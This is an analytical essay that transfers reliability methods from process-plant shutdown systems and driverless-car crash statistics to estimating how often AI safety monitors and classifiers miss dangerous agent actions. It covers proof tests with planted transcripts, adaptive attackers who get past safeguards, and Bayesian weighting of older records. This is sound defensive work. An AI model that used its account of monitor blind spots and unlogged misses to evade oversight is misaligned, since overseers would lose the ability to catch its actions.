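The handbook's pressure transmitter has 1.36 dangerous failures per million hours. Self-checks detect 65% of them, which leaves 0.48 per million hours undetected. If the transmitter is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours, its average probability of failure on demand is the undetected failure rate times half that interval, 0.48 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,380, or about 0.0021. The transmitter would fail on about one demand in 480.

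| Change to the example | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0021 |
| Tests every six months | 0.0011 |
| Self-checks detect 30% of dangerous failures instead of 65% | 0.0042 |
| Yearly tests find only 90% of hidden failures, with a complete test every ten years | 0.0040 |
| Level transmitter (1.9 undetected failures per million hours) | 0.0083 |

An incomplete test has such a large effect because the failures it cannot detect stay hidden for an average of five years instead of six months. To get the failure probability of a whole system, engineers add the probabilities for the sensor, the logic unit and the valve, since a failure of any one can prevent a shutdown.

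If a plant installs two level transmitters and needs only one to work, most joint failures come from shared causes. With the handbook's beta factor of 10%, shared causes give a joint failure probability of about 0.0008, roughly nine times the probability that separate failures coincide. SINTEF revised its beta factors using some 12,000 maintenance notifications. When a plant has three components and needs only one, the handbook halves the factor, which means that a cause that disables two often leaves the third working. If the same were true of AI safeguards, a third layer would help more than the earlier table shows, but plant records are weak evidence about monitors that share a language model.

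### Predictions for three valves

New equipment has no field record, so engineers often predict its failure rate from its parts. They list the ways each part can fail, look up a rate for each in a database, and add together the rates of failures that have the same effect on the device. *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data* (Bukowski, Goble and Harris, 2021) checks such predictions for three types of valve. The soft-seat relief valves were at the Savannah River Site, a US government facility in South Carolina. The hard-seat relief valves belonged to an unnamed US company, and the gate valves were on a North Sea oil and gas platform. The rates below are in failures per billion hours.

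| Valve | Number | Million hours | Failures | Predicted rate | Field estimate | 70% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-seat, weaker site practice | 131 | 3.7 | 1 | 226 | 268 | 183 to 905 |
| Soft-seat, average site practice | 140 | 5.5 | 0 | 87 | 99 | 29 to 343 |
| Hard-seat | 8 | 1.4 | 1 | 661 | 705 | 482 to 2,378 |
| Gate | 60 | 1.1 | 0 | 554 | 523 | 155 to 1,805 |

(The paper prints 115 for the lower bound of the hard-seat interval and 1,850 for the upper bound of the gate-valve interval. The values in the table follow from its own formula.)

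Two failures in 11.7 million hours are too few to support the method as strongly as Bukowski and colleagues conclude. They base their conclusion on every prediction being inside its interval and close to the field estimate. If the predictions were exactly right, the four groups would have 2.8 failures in total on average, so the two recorded failures are compatible with the predictions. At 95% confidence, they are also compatible with predictions that are 12 times too high or 2.5 times too low overall.

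The individual figures match this closely mostly by luck. One more failure in the first group would have doubled its field estimate to 537. The two groups without failures have field estimates only because, by convention, 0.55 is divided by the hours of operation. Even if all four predictions were perfect, the exact failure counts that match them this closely would occur only about 5% of the time.

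The predictions include an adjustment for site practice, scored from 0 to 4, that covers maintenance and safety culture. Assessors score a site by questionnaire or by a more precise audit. Bukowski and colleagues scored Savannah River at 1 for one period and 2 for another, and that one-point difference raises the predicted rate from 87 to 226. Without it, the prediction for the first group would have been 87, well below the interval's lower bound of 183. But with only one failure, the lower bound depends heavily on the formula used. The more usual formula gives 44, so 87 would have been above the bound and the adjustment would not have been necessary.

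Adjusting for maintenance is sensible, since a neglected valve presumably fails more often. But Bukowski and colleagues also suggest using the gap between prediction and field estimate to measure a site's maintenance practice. Any wrong prediction could then be explained as unusually good or bad maintenance. They do not say whether they scored the sites before they knew the failure counts, and Goble works for exida, which sells the prediction method. The rates also combine safe failures, dangerous failures and leaks, so the study does not test the rate of undetected dangerous failures, which is the rate that goes into the formula.

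### Failure rates from operating records

SINTEF's researchers argue for basing the calculation on field data from the start. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* (2021) points out that the process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires failure data from similar devices in a similar environment. The 2021 handbook draws on 54 facilities and more than three billion hours of operation for equipment above the water. Experts classified about 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders by hand. According to Ottermo and colleagues, manufacturers' figures often don't match operating records because the figures tend to leave out failures caused by installation and operation.

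In the handbook's data, plants recorded 57 undetected dangerous failures of level transmitters in 30 million hours, a rate of 1.9 per million hours with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 2.4. The 2013 edition gave a rate of 1.0, so a plant that relied on it would have underestimated the transmitters' probability of failure by almost half. Ottermo and colleagues attribute the increase to a larger record and to the difficulty of measuring levels in complicated applications.

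The narrow interval describes the average transmitter, and the rate at a particular plant can be far from that average. Rates at individual facilities ranged from 1.1 to 7.2 per million hours, although the highest is based on two failures. One type of transmitter, often used in simple storage tanks, had a rate of 0.7, while another had 3.2. The rates also depend on how the experts counted failures. At one facility, they removed seven failures that repeated or shared a cause, leaving 12. Including the seven would have raised the rate from 3.6 to 5.8.

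Dupont, Litz and Netter, in *Field-Based Evaluation of PFD Values for Safety-Related Loop Typicals*, evaluated whole shutdown systems instead of single components. Their records, which NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies, has gathered from its members since 2003, cover more than 12,000 single-channel and 10,000 dual-channel systems. Dupont and colleagues report large deficiencies in calculations built up from component failure rates, and attribute many of the problems to a lack of reliable rates. Their record is much larger than the one for the 339 valves, so their criticism probably deserves more weight. Both results could still be right, because an accurate prediction for a valve does not account for a badly installed sensor.

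### Why warranty returns understate failure rates

Manufacturers have their own field data from warranty returns, but customers don't send back every device that fails. Many replace a cheap device without reporting the failure, and nobody files a claim for a device that fails after the warranty ends. So exida treats the failure rate calculated from warranty returns as a lower bound. It assumes that customers return 10%, 50% or 70% of failed devices, depending on the manufacturer's service policy and the product's price.

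If customers return 20 devices from a population that has run for 10 million hours, the apparent failure rate is 2 per million hours. The true rate is 2.9 if they returned 70% of the devices that failed, and 20 if they returned 10%. The estimate therefore depends much more on the assumed share than on a few extra returns. A developer who counts users' reports of a safeguard's misses has the same problem, and usually has no survey of how many users report them.

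Some devices record their own running hours. exida averages the hours at which returned devices failed and converts the average to a failure rate. It treats this rate as an upper bound because the calculation leaves out devices that are still working. That bound can be very loose. Suppose 100 devices run for 10,000 hours each, except for two that fail after 2,000 and 8,000 hours. The average of 5,000 hours implies 200 failures per million hours, but two failures in 990,000 hours of total use is a rate of about 2 per million. exida expects its predictions to fall between the lower and upper bounds, and about twice a year one is near or below the lower bound. The check can catch a prediction that is too low, but could easily miss one that is several times too high.

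### Disengagements of driverless cars

California used to require companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined these as occasions when the autonomous mode switched off because the technology had failed or because safe driving required it. Pan and colleagues, whose comparison of Waymo and Zoox appears earlier, also estimated trends from 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

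Waymo's disengagement rate per mile appeared to fall by 2.1% a month, or nearly 40% over the two years. The standard error was 1.1 percentage points, so the improvement was borderline statistically significant. That standard error assumes that disengagements happen independently, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was twice what independence would produce, perhaps because one software fault or difficult route caused several disengagements. Allowing for the extra variation raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance.

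Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement after the same correction, with Cruise's rate falling by 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%. Waymo may have improved too, but these data are not enough to establish it, and Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor it rather than claiming progress. Misses by an AI safeguard probably cluster in the same way. If one unusual tool causes 20 misses in a week, a developer who treats them as independent will be too confident about any trend.

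The number of disengagements also depends on the judgment of the person in the driver's seat. A cautious driver takes over more often, which raises the count. The count also leaves out dangerous driving that nobody interrupts. California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to Automotive Fleet.

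The new rules define a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that stops the car from driving reliably. This excludes precautionary takeovers, but it may also exclude cases where everything worked as designed and the car made a bad decision. A similar definition for AI safeguards would leave out most misses, because a classifier that wrongly allows an action has usually not malfunctioned.

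### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crash records do not depend on a test driver's decision to take over. The latest figures come from Waymo, which reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's *Safety Impact* gives more detail for the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, with crashes per million miles:

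| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Correction for unreported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower | 32% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower | None |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower | None |

Driverless car companies must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, but most records of human drivers' crashes begin with a police report. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing all reports would therefore count many scrapes for driverless cars but not for human drivers. Waymo instead compares outcomes that can be identified in both kinds of record, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

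People also fail to report some injury crashes to the police. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% go unreported, so the police-reported rate is divided by 0.68 to correct for this. Without the correction, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.66 instead of 3.91, and Waymo's would be 73% lower instead of 82%. An error in the correction could therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage but not remove it. The other two outcomes are uncorrected because Waymo has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If some do, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

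The serious-injury result is less precise because it depends on few crashes. The published percentages imply about three, compared with 50 expected for human drivers. An exact 95% interval for three crashes puts the reduction between 82% and 99%.

The comparison with human drivers also depends on where and when the cars drive. Human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives and 2.03 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo weights the human rates by the areas in which its cars drive, but it cannot adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

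*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of federal crash reports from all operators, reports that half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty and so had no passengers to injure. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. Empty cars probably also explain some of Waymo's advantage in injuries, but the 42% does not apply directly to Waymo's 82%, which concerns crashes per mile. Airbag deployments should depend less on whether anyone is inside, and Waymo's advantage there is just as large.

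Jang also found that a tow is a poor sign of a serious crash. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in just 159, even though the driverless car was more often stationary. Companies tow a driverless car that cannot restart by itself, however minor the damage. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seem to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only tows of the other vehicle count, no reversing crashes remain.

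Companies label driverless trips differently. Waymo enters "None" for the driver, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other, and might mistake this for a sample of the whole industry. Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang had a language model read these descriptions. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven. A developer that uses a model to grade its own staff's incident reports should expect a similar bias.

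Other comparisons also favour Waymo. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. Insurance claims are a separate record with a different threshold. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers generally and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars.

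Careless matching can produce a very different result. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, not far below the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But it warns that the incident database includes near misses and software problems, and that the rate divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. Rates cannot be compared for most other companies, because few publish their mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that without mileage, the number of crash reports reflects how much the cars drive as well as how safely they drive.

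### What carries over to AI safeguards

The formula for shutdown systems applies to AI safeguards that can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a software update disconnects a monitor from its logs about once a year, and nobody learns of it until the next test. If the developer tests the monitor once a week by sending a planted dangerous transcript through it, the monitor will be disconnected about 1% of the time. With monthly tests, that rises to about 4%. A monitor that misses 10% of demands when it works would miss about 11% overall with weekly tests and 14% with monthly ones.

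The formula does not apply to errors of judgment. A valve that closes in a test will probably close the next day, and if it sticks, staff can repair it. A classifier that catches one planted command may still miss a different one every time, however often the developer repeats the test. SINTEF would call this a systematic failure, meaning one caused by design rather than wear.

Plant engineers can also combine many years of records because their equipment changes slowly. The level transmitter rate covers 2006 to 2019, and the record for the eight hard-seat valves covers 26 years. An AI classifier may change several times in a year, and each change can make its record out of date. Driverless cars also receive software updates, so a total over 270 million miles could hide a recent deterioration. However, an AI safeguard in a popular product might face more demands in a week than a shutdown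 valve does in its lifetime, so a short record could be enough if somebody identified the misses.

Plant methods are a better guide to an agent's ordinary mistakes than to deliberate attacks, because attackers seek out a safeguard's weaknesses. In a plant, a stuck safety valve does not make the pressure in the pipe more likely to rise.

Process plants, driverless cars and AI safeguards differ most in their records. A plant can estimate a valve's failure rate without counting real demands, because proof tests create demands at known times and operating hours measure exposure. A car crash usually leaves damage, and the law requires a report. When an AI monitor misses something, there is often no damage and no legal duty to report it, and Pan and colleagues find that AI incident records rarely include exposure. Planted cases are the closest thing AI developers have to proof tests, if they log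 each one with its date and the version of the safeguard.

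## Updating an estimate with records from comparable systems

A new safeguard has no field record, and its developer may have only a few dozen test cases to go on. If an older safeguard did a similar job, its record can improve the estimate. The developer has to:

1. choose one or more comparable systems;
2. recount their failures under the new safeguard's definitions;
3. correct the counts for failures that nobody recorded;
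4. decide how much weight each record deserves;
5. combine the weighted records with the new safeguard's own test results;
6. forecast how many demands the new safeguard will miss over a stated period;
7. check the forecast against what happens.

Recounting failures is tedious, but it can matter more than any of the statistics. Plants define failure so differently that their recorded failure rates differ by a factor of 2 to 20, according to exida's *Combining Field Failure Data with New Instrument Design Margins* (2014).

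### Choosing a comparable system

Two safeguards can have the same name and still be poor evidence about each other. Six features deserve a check.

| Feature | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Task | The older safeguard scanned web pages for planted instructions, and the new one approves commands |
| Users | Professional programmers used the older product, and the new one is open to everyone |
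| Threats | The older record covers agents' own mistakes, and the new safeguard will also face attackers |
| Model family | The new agent writes less about its intentions, so a monitor has less to read |
| Coverage | Edits to project files skipped the older safeguard but will reach the new one |
| Logging | Users reported the older safeguard's misses, and auditors will look for the new one's |

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss when the errors of other classifiers can count as evidence about a driverless car's safety monitor. They ask for an argument that the task, sensors, operating conditions and threshold are similar. The threshold is easy to forget, but it can matter, as in auto mode, where the full classifier had more than twice the miss rate of its first stage alone.

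A mismatch does not always make the whole record unusable. If the older safeguard's log separates deletions from data leaks, and only the leaks have changed, the developer can still use the deletion records.

### What safety standards require of a prior record

Process plants have formal rules for relying on a device's record in comparable systems. *Prior use*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, allows a plant to use an existing device without the usual proof of how its maker avoided design faults, if the plant has enough verifiable experience from very similar applications.

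IEC (2003), the first edition of the process-industry standard IEC 61511, lists what that evidence must include: the maker's quality and configuration management, an exact specification of the device, its performance in similar operating profiles and environments, and the volume of experience. For programmable devices, the evidence must also cover which functions and configurations people used. If a programmable logic unit will work under conditions that differ from its earlier use, somebody must identify the differences and show by analysis and testing that design faults are still unlikely to cause failures. The edition that replaced it, IEC (2016), keeps a clause on prior use.

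The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls these requirements very demanding. It requires at least proof that the application is clearly comparable, recorded hours in use, a history of firmware revisions, and a formal data-collection system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. Most AI safeguards would fail the last requirement because their developers cannot find most of the cases the safeguards miss.

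The amount of experience needed depends on the confidence required. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* calculates it for a dangerous failure rate of one in ten million hours. IEC 61508 requires 95% confidence, which takes 30 million hours without a failure. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, requires 70%, which takes 12 million. By the same arithmetic, showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 demands without a miss at 95% confidence and about 1,200 at 70%. A reader comparing two "proven" safeguards should check which confidence level each developer used.

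The 2003 standard also prohibits the use of artificial intelligence, or reconfiguration while running, in any logic unit that relies on prior use at the second of the standard's four safety levels. The standard does not explain this, but a likely reason is that such a system's past behaviour is a weak guide to its future behaviour. Developers of AI safeguards cannot meet this condition, so they have to show how far their old records still apply.

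### Updating a miss rate

Bayesian updating combines an older record with new tests by treating the miss rate as uncertain and revising a distribution of beliefs about it. For a miss rate, the convenient choice is the beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as having already seen a misses and b catches. After k misses in n demands, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its mean is

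(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Beta-binomial updating combines a beta prior with the recorded counts of misses and catches. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, also called the Jeffreys prior, adds half a miss and half a catch to those counts, so it has little influence once there are a few dozen demands.

Suppose a comparable safeguard missed 30 of 200 demands in use, and the new one missed 2 of 60 in tests. The developer gives the older record a weight w between 0 and 1, which multiplies both its misses and its demands:

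estimate = (0.5 + 30w + 2) / (1 + 200w + 60)

At a weight of one-fifth, the older record counts as 6 misses in 40 demands, and the estimate is 8.5 / 101, or 8.4%.

| Weight of older record | Counts as | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval | Probability that the miss rate is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tests alone) | Nothing | 4.1% | 0.7% to 10.3% | 97% |
| 1/10 | 3 of 20 | 6.8% | 2.4% to 13.1% | 87% |
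| 1/5 | 6 of 40 | 8.4% | 3.9% to 14.5% | 74% |
| 1/2 | 15 of 100 | 10.9% | 6.6% to 16.1% | 39% |
| 1 | 30 of 200 | 12.5% | 8.7% to 16.7% | 11% |

A developer who has promised a miss rate below 10% could report either 97% or 11% confidence from the same two records, depending on the weighting. The prior matters much less here, since a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), would change the estimate at one-fifth weight from 8.4% to 8.8%.

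The two records also suggest different miss rates. If both safeguards had the same miss rate, a test result as good as 2 misses in 60 would occur only about 1% of the time. The new safeguard may be better, in which case the older record deserves little weight. Its test cases may instead be easier than real demands, in which case the older record is more realistic and deserves more weight.

The developer can easily check whether the test cases are as hard as real demands by running the older safeguard on the same 60 cases. If it misses about nine, as expected from its field record, the cases are about as hard as real demands and the new safeguard is probably an improvement. If it misses only two, the cases are too easy and the 4.1% estimate is probably too low.

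### Choosing the weight

With only one older record, the data can't determine how much weight to give it. The weight is a judgement about how many demands on the new safeguard each older demand should count as, and there are several reasons to lower it.

Clustering is one reason to give a record less weight. If the variance of a record's counts is twice what independent events would produce, as it was for Waymo's monthly disengagements, the developer should give the record about half the weight it would otherwise get.

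Corrections for unrecorded failures add uncertainty that the formula leaves out. Suppose the older log shows 170 catches and 15 misses that users reported, and the developer thinks users report half of all misses. This gives the 30 misses in 200 demands. If users report three-quarters of misses, the safeguard missed about 20 of 190, and if they report a third, it missed 45 of 215. At one-fifth weight, the estimate for the new safeguard would be 6.6% in the first case and 11.1% in the second, instead of 8.4%.

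Version changes make a record less relevant, and a new model matters more than a new colour scheme. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each software or policy change as a repair. They also list, as a direction for research, reliability growth models that include the version. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a cautious way to handle a fault that is fixed after a miss, which goes back to Littlewood and Wright (1997). The developer keeps both the miss and the earlier successes in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. This is more cautious than dropping the miss and keeping the successes, which a developer may be tempted to do.

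Adapting attackers are harder to allow for, because lowering an old record's weight reduces its influence but does not correct a known bias. If people have learned to get past such safeguards since the record ended, the true miss rate has probably risen, and the developer needs new tests by skilled attackers. I would give a record of last year's attacks almost no weight in any claim about this year's.

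Discounting an older record can also be the less cautious choice. In the example, the older record shows worse performance than the new tests, so discounting it makes the new safeguard look better. Developers should therefore set the older record's weight before they see the new results, and publish the estimate at several weights.

### Estimating the weight from several systems

When several older systems have records, a hierarchical model can estimate how much weight to give those records. It assumes that each system has its own miss rate and that all these rates come from a common distribution. If the older systems have similar rates, their records get heavy weight and the new system's estimate is pulled close to those rates. If their rates vary widely, the estimate depends mostly on the new system's own tests.

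Suppose five earlier safeguards faced 200 demands each, and they missed 15% on average.

| Misses by the five older safeguards | Range of miss rates | Worth of their 1,000 demands | Estimate for the new safeguard (2 misses in 60 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 | 9% to 21% | 78 demands | 9.9% |
| 6, 16, 30, 42, 56 | 3% to 28% | 13 demands | 5.4% |

These figures come from a simple version of the model, which fits a beta distribution to the mean and spread of the older rates after subtracting the variation due to chance. Even in the favourable case, 1,000 older demands inform the estimate only as much as 78 new ones. More demands on the same five safeguards would hardly change this, because the differences between systems would remain.

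Five systems are also too few to measure the spread well. A full hierarchical model treats the spread as uncertain, which usually widens the interval. With a single older system, there is no spread to measure, so the analyst must again choose the weight by judgement.

The model also assumes that, before seeing any results, the developer has no reason to expect the new system to be better or worse than the others. This assumption is doubtful if each safeguard was meant to improve on the last, or if attackers improve over time. The developer could add a trend to the model, but five records would give only a rough estimate of it.

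Plant engineers face the same choice between pooling and separating records. Bukowski and colleagues limited the analysis of each valve to a single site because safety culture affects failure rates and differs between sites. This avoided mixing unlike records but left one failure or none in each group. A hierarchical model would have estimated a separate rate for each site while drawing some information from the other sites' records.

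### Updating an event rate

Some quantities have no fixed number of demands. A developer may want to know how many dangerous actions agents attempt per 100,000 sessions, which is a prevalence. For counts over an amount of exposure, the usual model is the Poisson distribution, and the convenient prior is the gamma distribution. A Gamma(a, b) prior has the effect of having already seen a events in b units of exposure. After k events in T units, the estimate is

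(a + k) / (b + T)

Suppose agents in the older product attempted 40 dangerous actions in 400,000 sessions, and agents in the new product attempted one dangerous action in their first 50,000 sessions. The Jeffreys prior for a rate adds half an event to the count of attempts and nothing to the number of sessions.

| Weight of older records | Dangerous actions per million sessions | Miss rate | Misses per million sessions |
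|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.1% | 1.2 |
| 1/5 | 73 | 8.4% | 6 |
| 1 | 92 | 12.5% | 11.5 |

The last column assumes that every dangerous action reaches the safeguard and that the two estimates are independent. The forecast of misses varies more than ninefold with the weight given to the older records, because that weight affects both the prevalence and the miss rate. The two can be weighted differently. For example, a new model in an old product may behave quite differently while the safeguard stays the same. In that case, the older miss rate deserves more weight than the older prevalence.

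### Conservative Bayesian inference

The choice of prior has little effect on the estimate when a safeguard has missed dozens of demands, but a large effect when it has missed none. If the new safeguard had missed none of its 60 test cases, the estimated miss rate would be 0.8% with the Jeffreys prior and 1.6% with the uniform prior, and neither prior describes what anyone believes about the safeguard.

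Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that an assessor can rarely defend a complete prior but may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the reliability claim after the evidence is included.

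Write ε for the target miss rate, θ for the prior confidence that the safeguard meets it, and p for the less demanding miss rate that the developer wants to claim. If the safeguard has missed none of n demands, the worst prior puts all its probability on two values. The safeguard either only just meets the target, with probability θ, or is only just worse than the claim, with probability 1 − θ. The confidence in the claim is then at least

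θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a claim of at most 1% and a target of 0.1%, the number of demands without a miss that gives 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Demands without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| Conventional test, with no prior | 299 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, a conventional test needs 275 million miles without a death. Their method needs 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident.

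The updated estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior confidence, and comparable systems are one source for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, and then reducing that share to allow for doubts about the data. An assessor with only three or four such systems to examine could hardly defend a prior confidence of 90%.

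A single failure has a large effect. To support one claim about driverless cars after one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, while the Jeffreys prior requires 0.9 billion. The conservative method requires more because the assessor has not ruled out that a car which meets the target is almost perfect. Such a car would very rarely have a fatal accident, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is worse than claimed.

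Salako and Muhammad show that the level of detail in the log can also matter. They consider a monitor whose log either separates misses from false alarms or records only that the monitor was wrong. This makes no difference as long as there are no failures. After one failure, an assessor with the vaguer log can regain the lost confidence through a finite run of correct decisions, but an assessor with the same prior beliefs and the detailed log may never regain it, however long the run. Salako and Muhammad conclude that vague logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when people try to use them conservatively. However, a finite run is also enough with the detailed log if the assessor can justify assuming a minimum rate for each type of error.

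The method usually assumes that demands are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about this assumption, and in one of its scenarios confidence stops rising no matter how many successful runs follow. Something similar could happen when a developer tests a classifier on thousands of rewordings of the same attack.

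### Carrying a record over to a new version

Developers often believe, but aren't certain, that a new version is at least as good as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much extra evidence a small doubt requires. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for the claim in the example above. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million. At 80%, B needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed without evidence from an earlier version.

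Discarding A's record would not reduce B's requirement to 69 million miles, because that figure relied on 90% confidence that A met its target. For B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A. Zhao and colleagues also find that an extremely long clean record for A can increase the testing B needs, because it supports the possibility that A is exceptionally good and B is worse.

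Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply similar reasoning to a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. They criticise the common practice of either reusing an old record in full or discarding it. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

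However, their figures for the resulting confidence seem too high. They report that adding the 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 summer ones raises the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. Priors that satisfy all their stated conditions give 82.7% and 84.7% instead, so the guaranteed minimum cannot be higher than that. The main conclusion still holds, because with these lower figures the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth only about 160 summer ones.

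For AI safeguards, the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one needs its own evidence. The developer could run both versions on the same demands and count the cases that only the new one misses, as Apollo did with auto mode.

### Checking the forecast

Suppose the new safeguard now meets 100 demands in use, and an audit finds that it missed 12. Each weight in the worked example gives a different forecast of the number of misses, and each forecast allows for both chance and uncertainty about the miss rate.

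| Weight of older record | Expected misses | 95% range | Probability of 12 or more | Probability of exactly 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 0 to 12 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1/5 | 8.4 | 2 to 17 | 20% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 12.5 | 6 to 21 | 58% | 10.3% |

The simplest check is to calculate how probable a result at least this extreme was under each forecast. Twelve or more misses would have been surprising under the forecast from tests alone, but not under the other two. However, all three 95% ranges include 12, so a developer who checked only whether the outcome fell within the range would have accepted all three forecasts.

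It takes many forecasts to learn much from how often outcomes fall within the predicted ranges. If 95% ranges are right, about one outcome in 20 will fall outside. If the forecasts are independent, three or more out of 20 will fall outside about 8% of the time, so 20 forecasts can expose ranges that are far too narrow but not ones that are slightly too narrow. Counting the outcomes that fall outside won't expose ranges that are too wide, such as those of a forecaster who always predicts between 0 and 100 misses.

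Scoring rules handle this by giving better scores to forecasts that are both accurate and precise. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result. The probability of exactly 12 misses was about ten times as high under the full-weight forecast as under the tests-alone forecast, which is fairly strong evidence for using the older record. It was less than twice as high as under the one-fifth forecast, so 100 demands are barely enough to distinguish full weight from one-fifth weight.

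For yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The one-fifth forecast gives a 27% probability to more than 10 misses, and the full-weight forecast gives 68%. If there are more than 10 misses, the one-fifth forecast scores (1 − 0.27)², or 0.53, and the full-weight forecast scores 0.10. Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe.

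A developer should also score a simple baseline forecast, such as the assumption that the new safeguard will miss the same share of demands as the old one. OpenAI's replay forecasts did not clearly beat a baseline of this kind. After several releases, the developer can see which weight would have scored best and use that weight for the next release. This calibrates the weight, but only the next release's record can validate it.

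### When no comparable system exists

For rare catastrophic failures, comparable systems may have no useful records. No AI system has a field record with enough catastrophes to estimate a rate, and a safeguard with no catastrophes in a million uses may not have met the demand that would cause one. Conservative inference does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the target the assessor already had some confidence in, and they accept that some reliability requirements will remain impossible to verify in practice.

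One reply is to estimate the catastrophe's rate from the rates of the more common steps that lead to it. If agents attempt something serious in one session in 1,000, the safeguard misses 1% of those attempts, and later review misses 1% of those that get through, a catastrophe occurs about once in ten million sessions. Comparable systems may well have records for each step. But this estimate assumes that catastrophic attempts resemble ordinary ones. If one serious attempt in 1,000 is of an unusual kind that gets past both the safeguard and the review, those attempts alone would cause a catastrophe once in a million sessions, ten times the estimated rate. A test on 300 serious attempts would have about a 74% chance of including none of them.

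Another option is to limit use until there is more evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for driverless cars. The company starts with a small deployment, calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure, and expands as safe operation raises that bound. This is a sensible way to limit exposure while there is little evidence, but it works less well when a single failure would be intolerable or when wider use attracts attackers whom a small trial did not.

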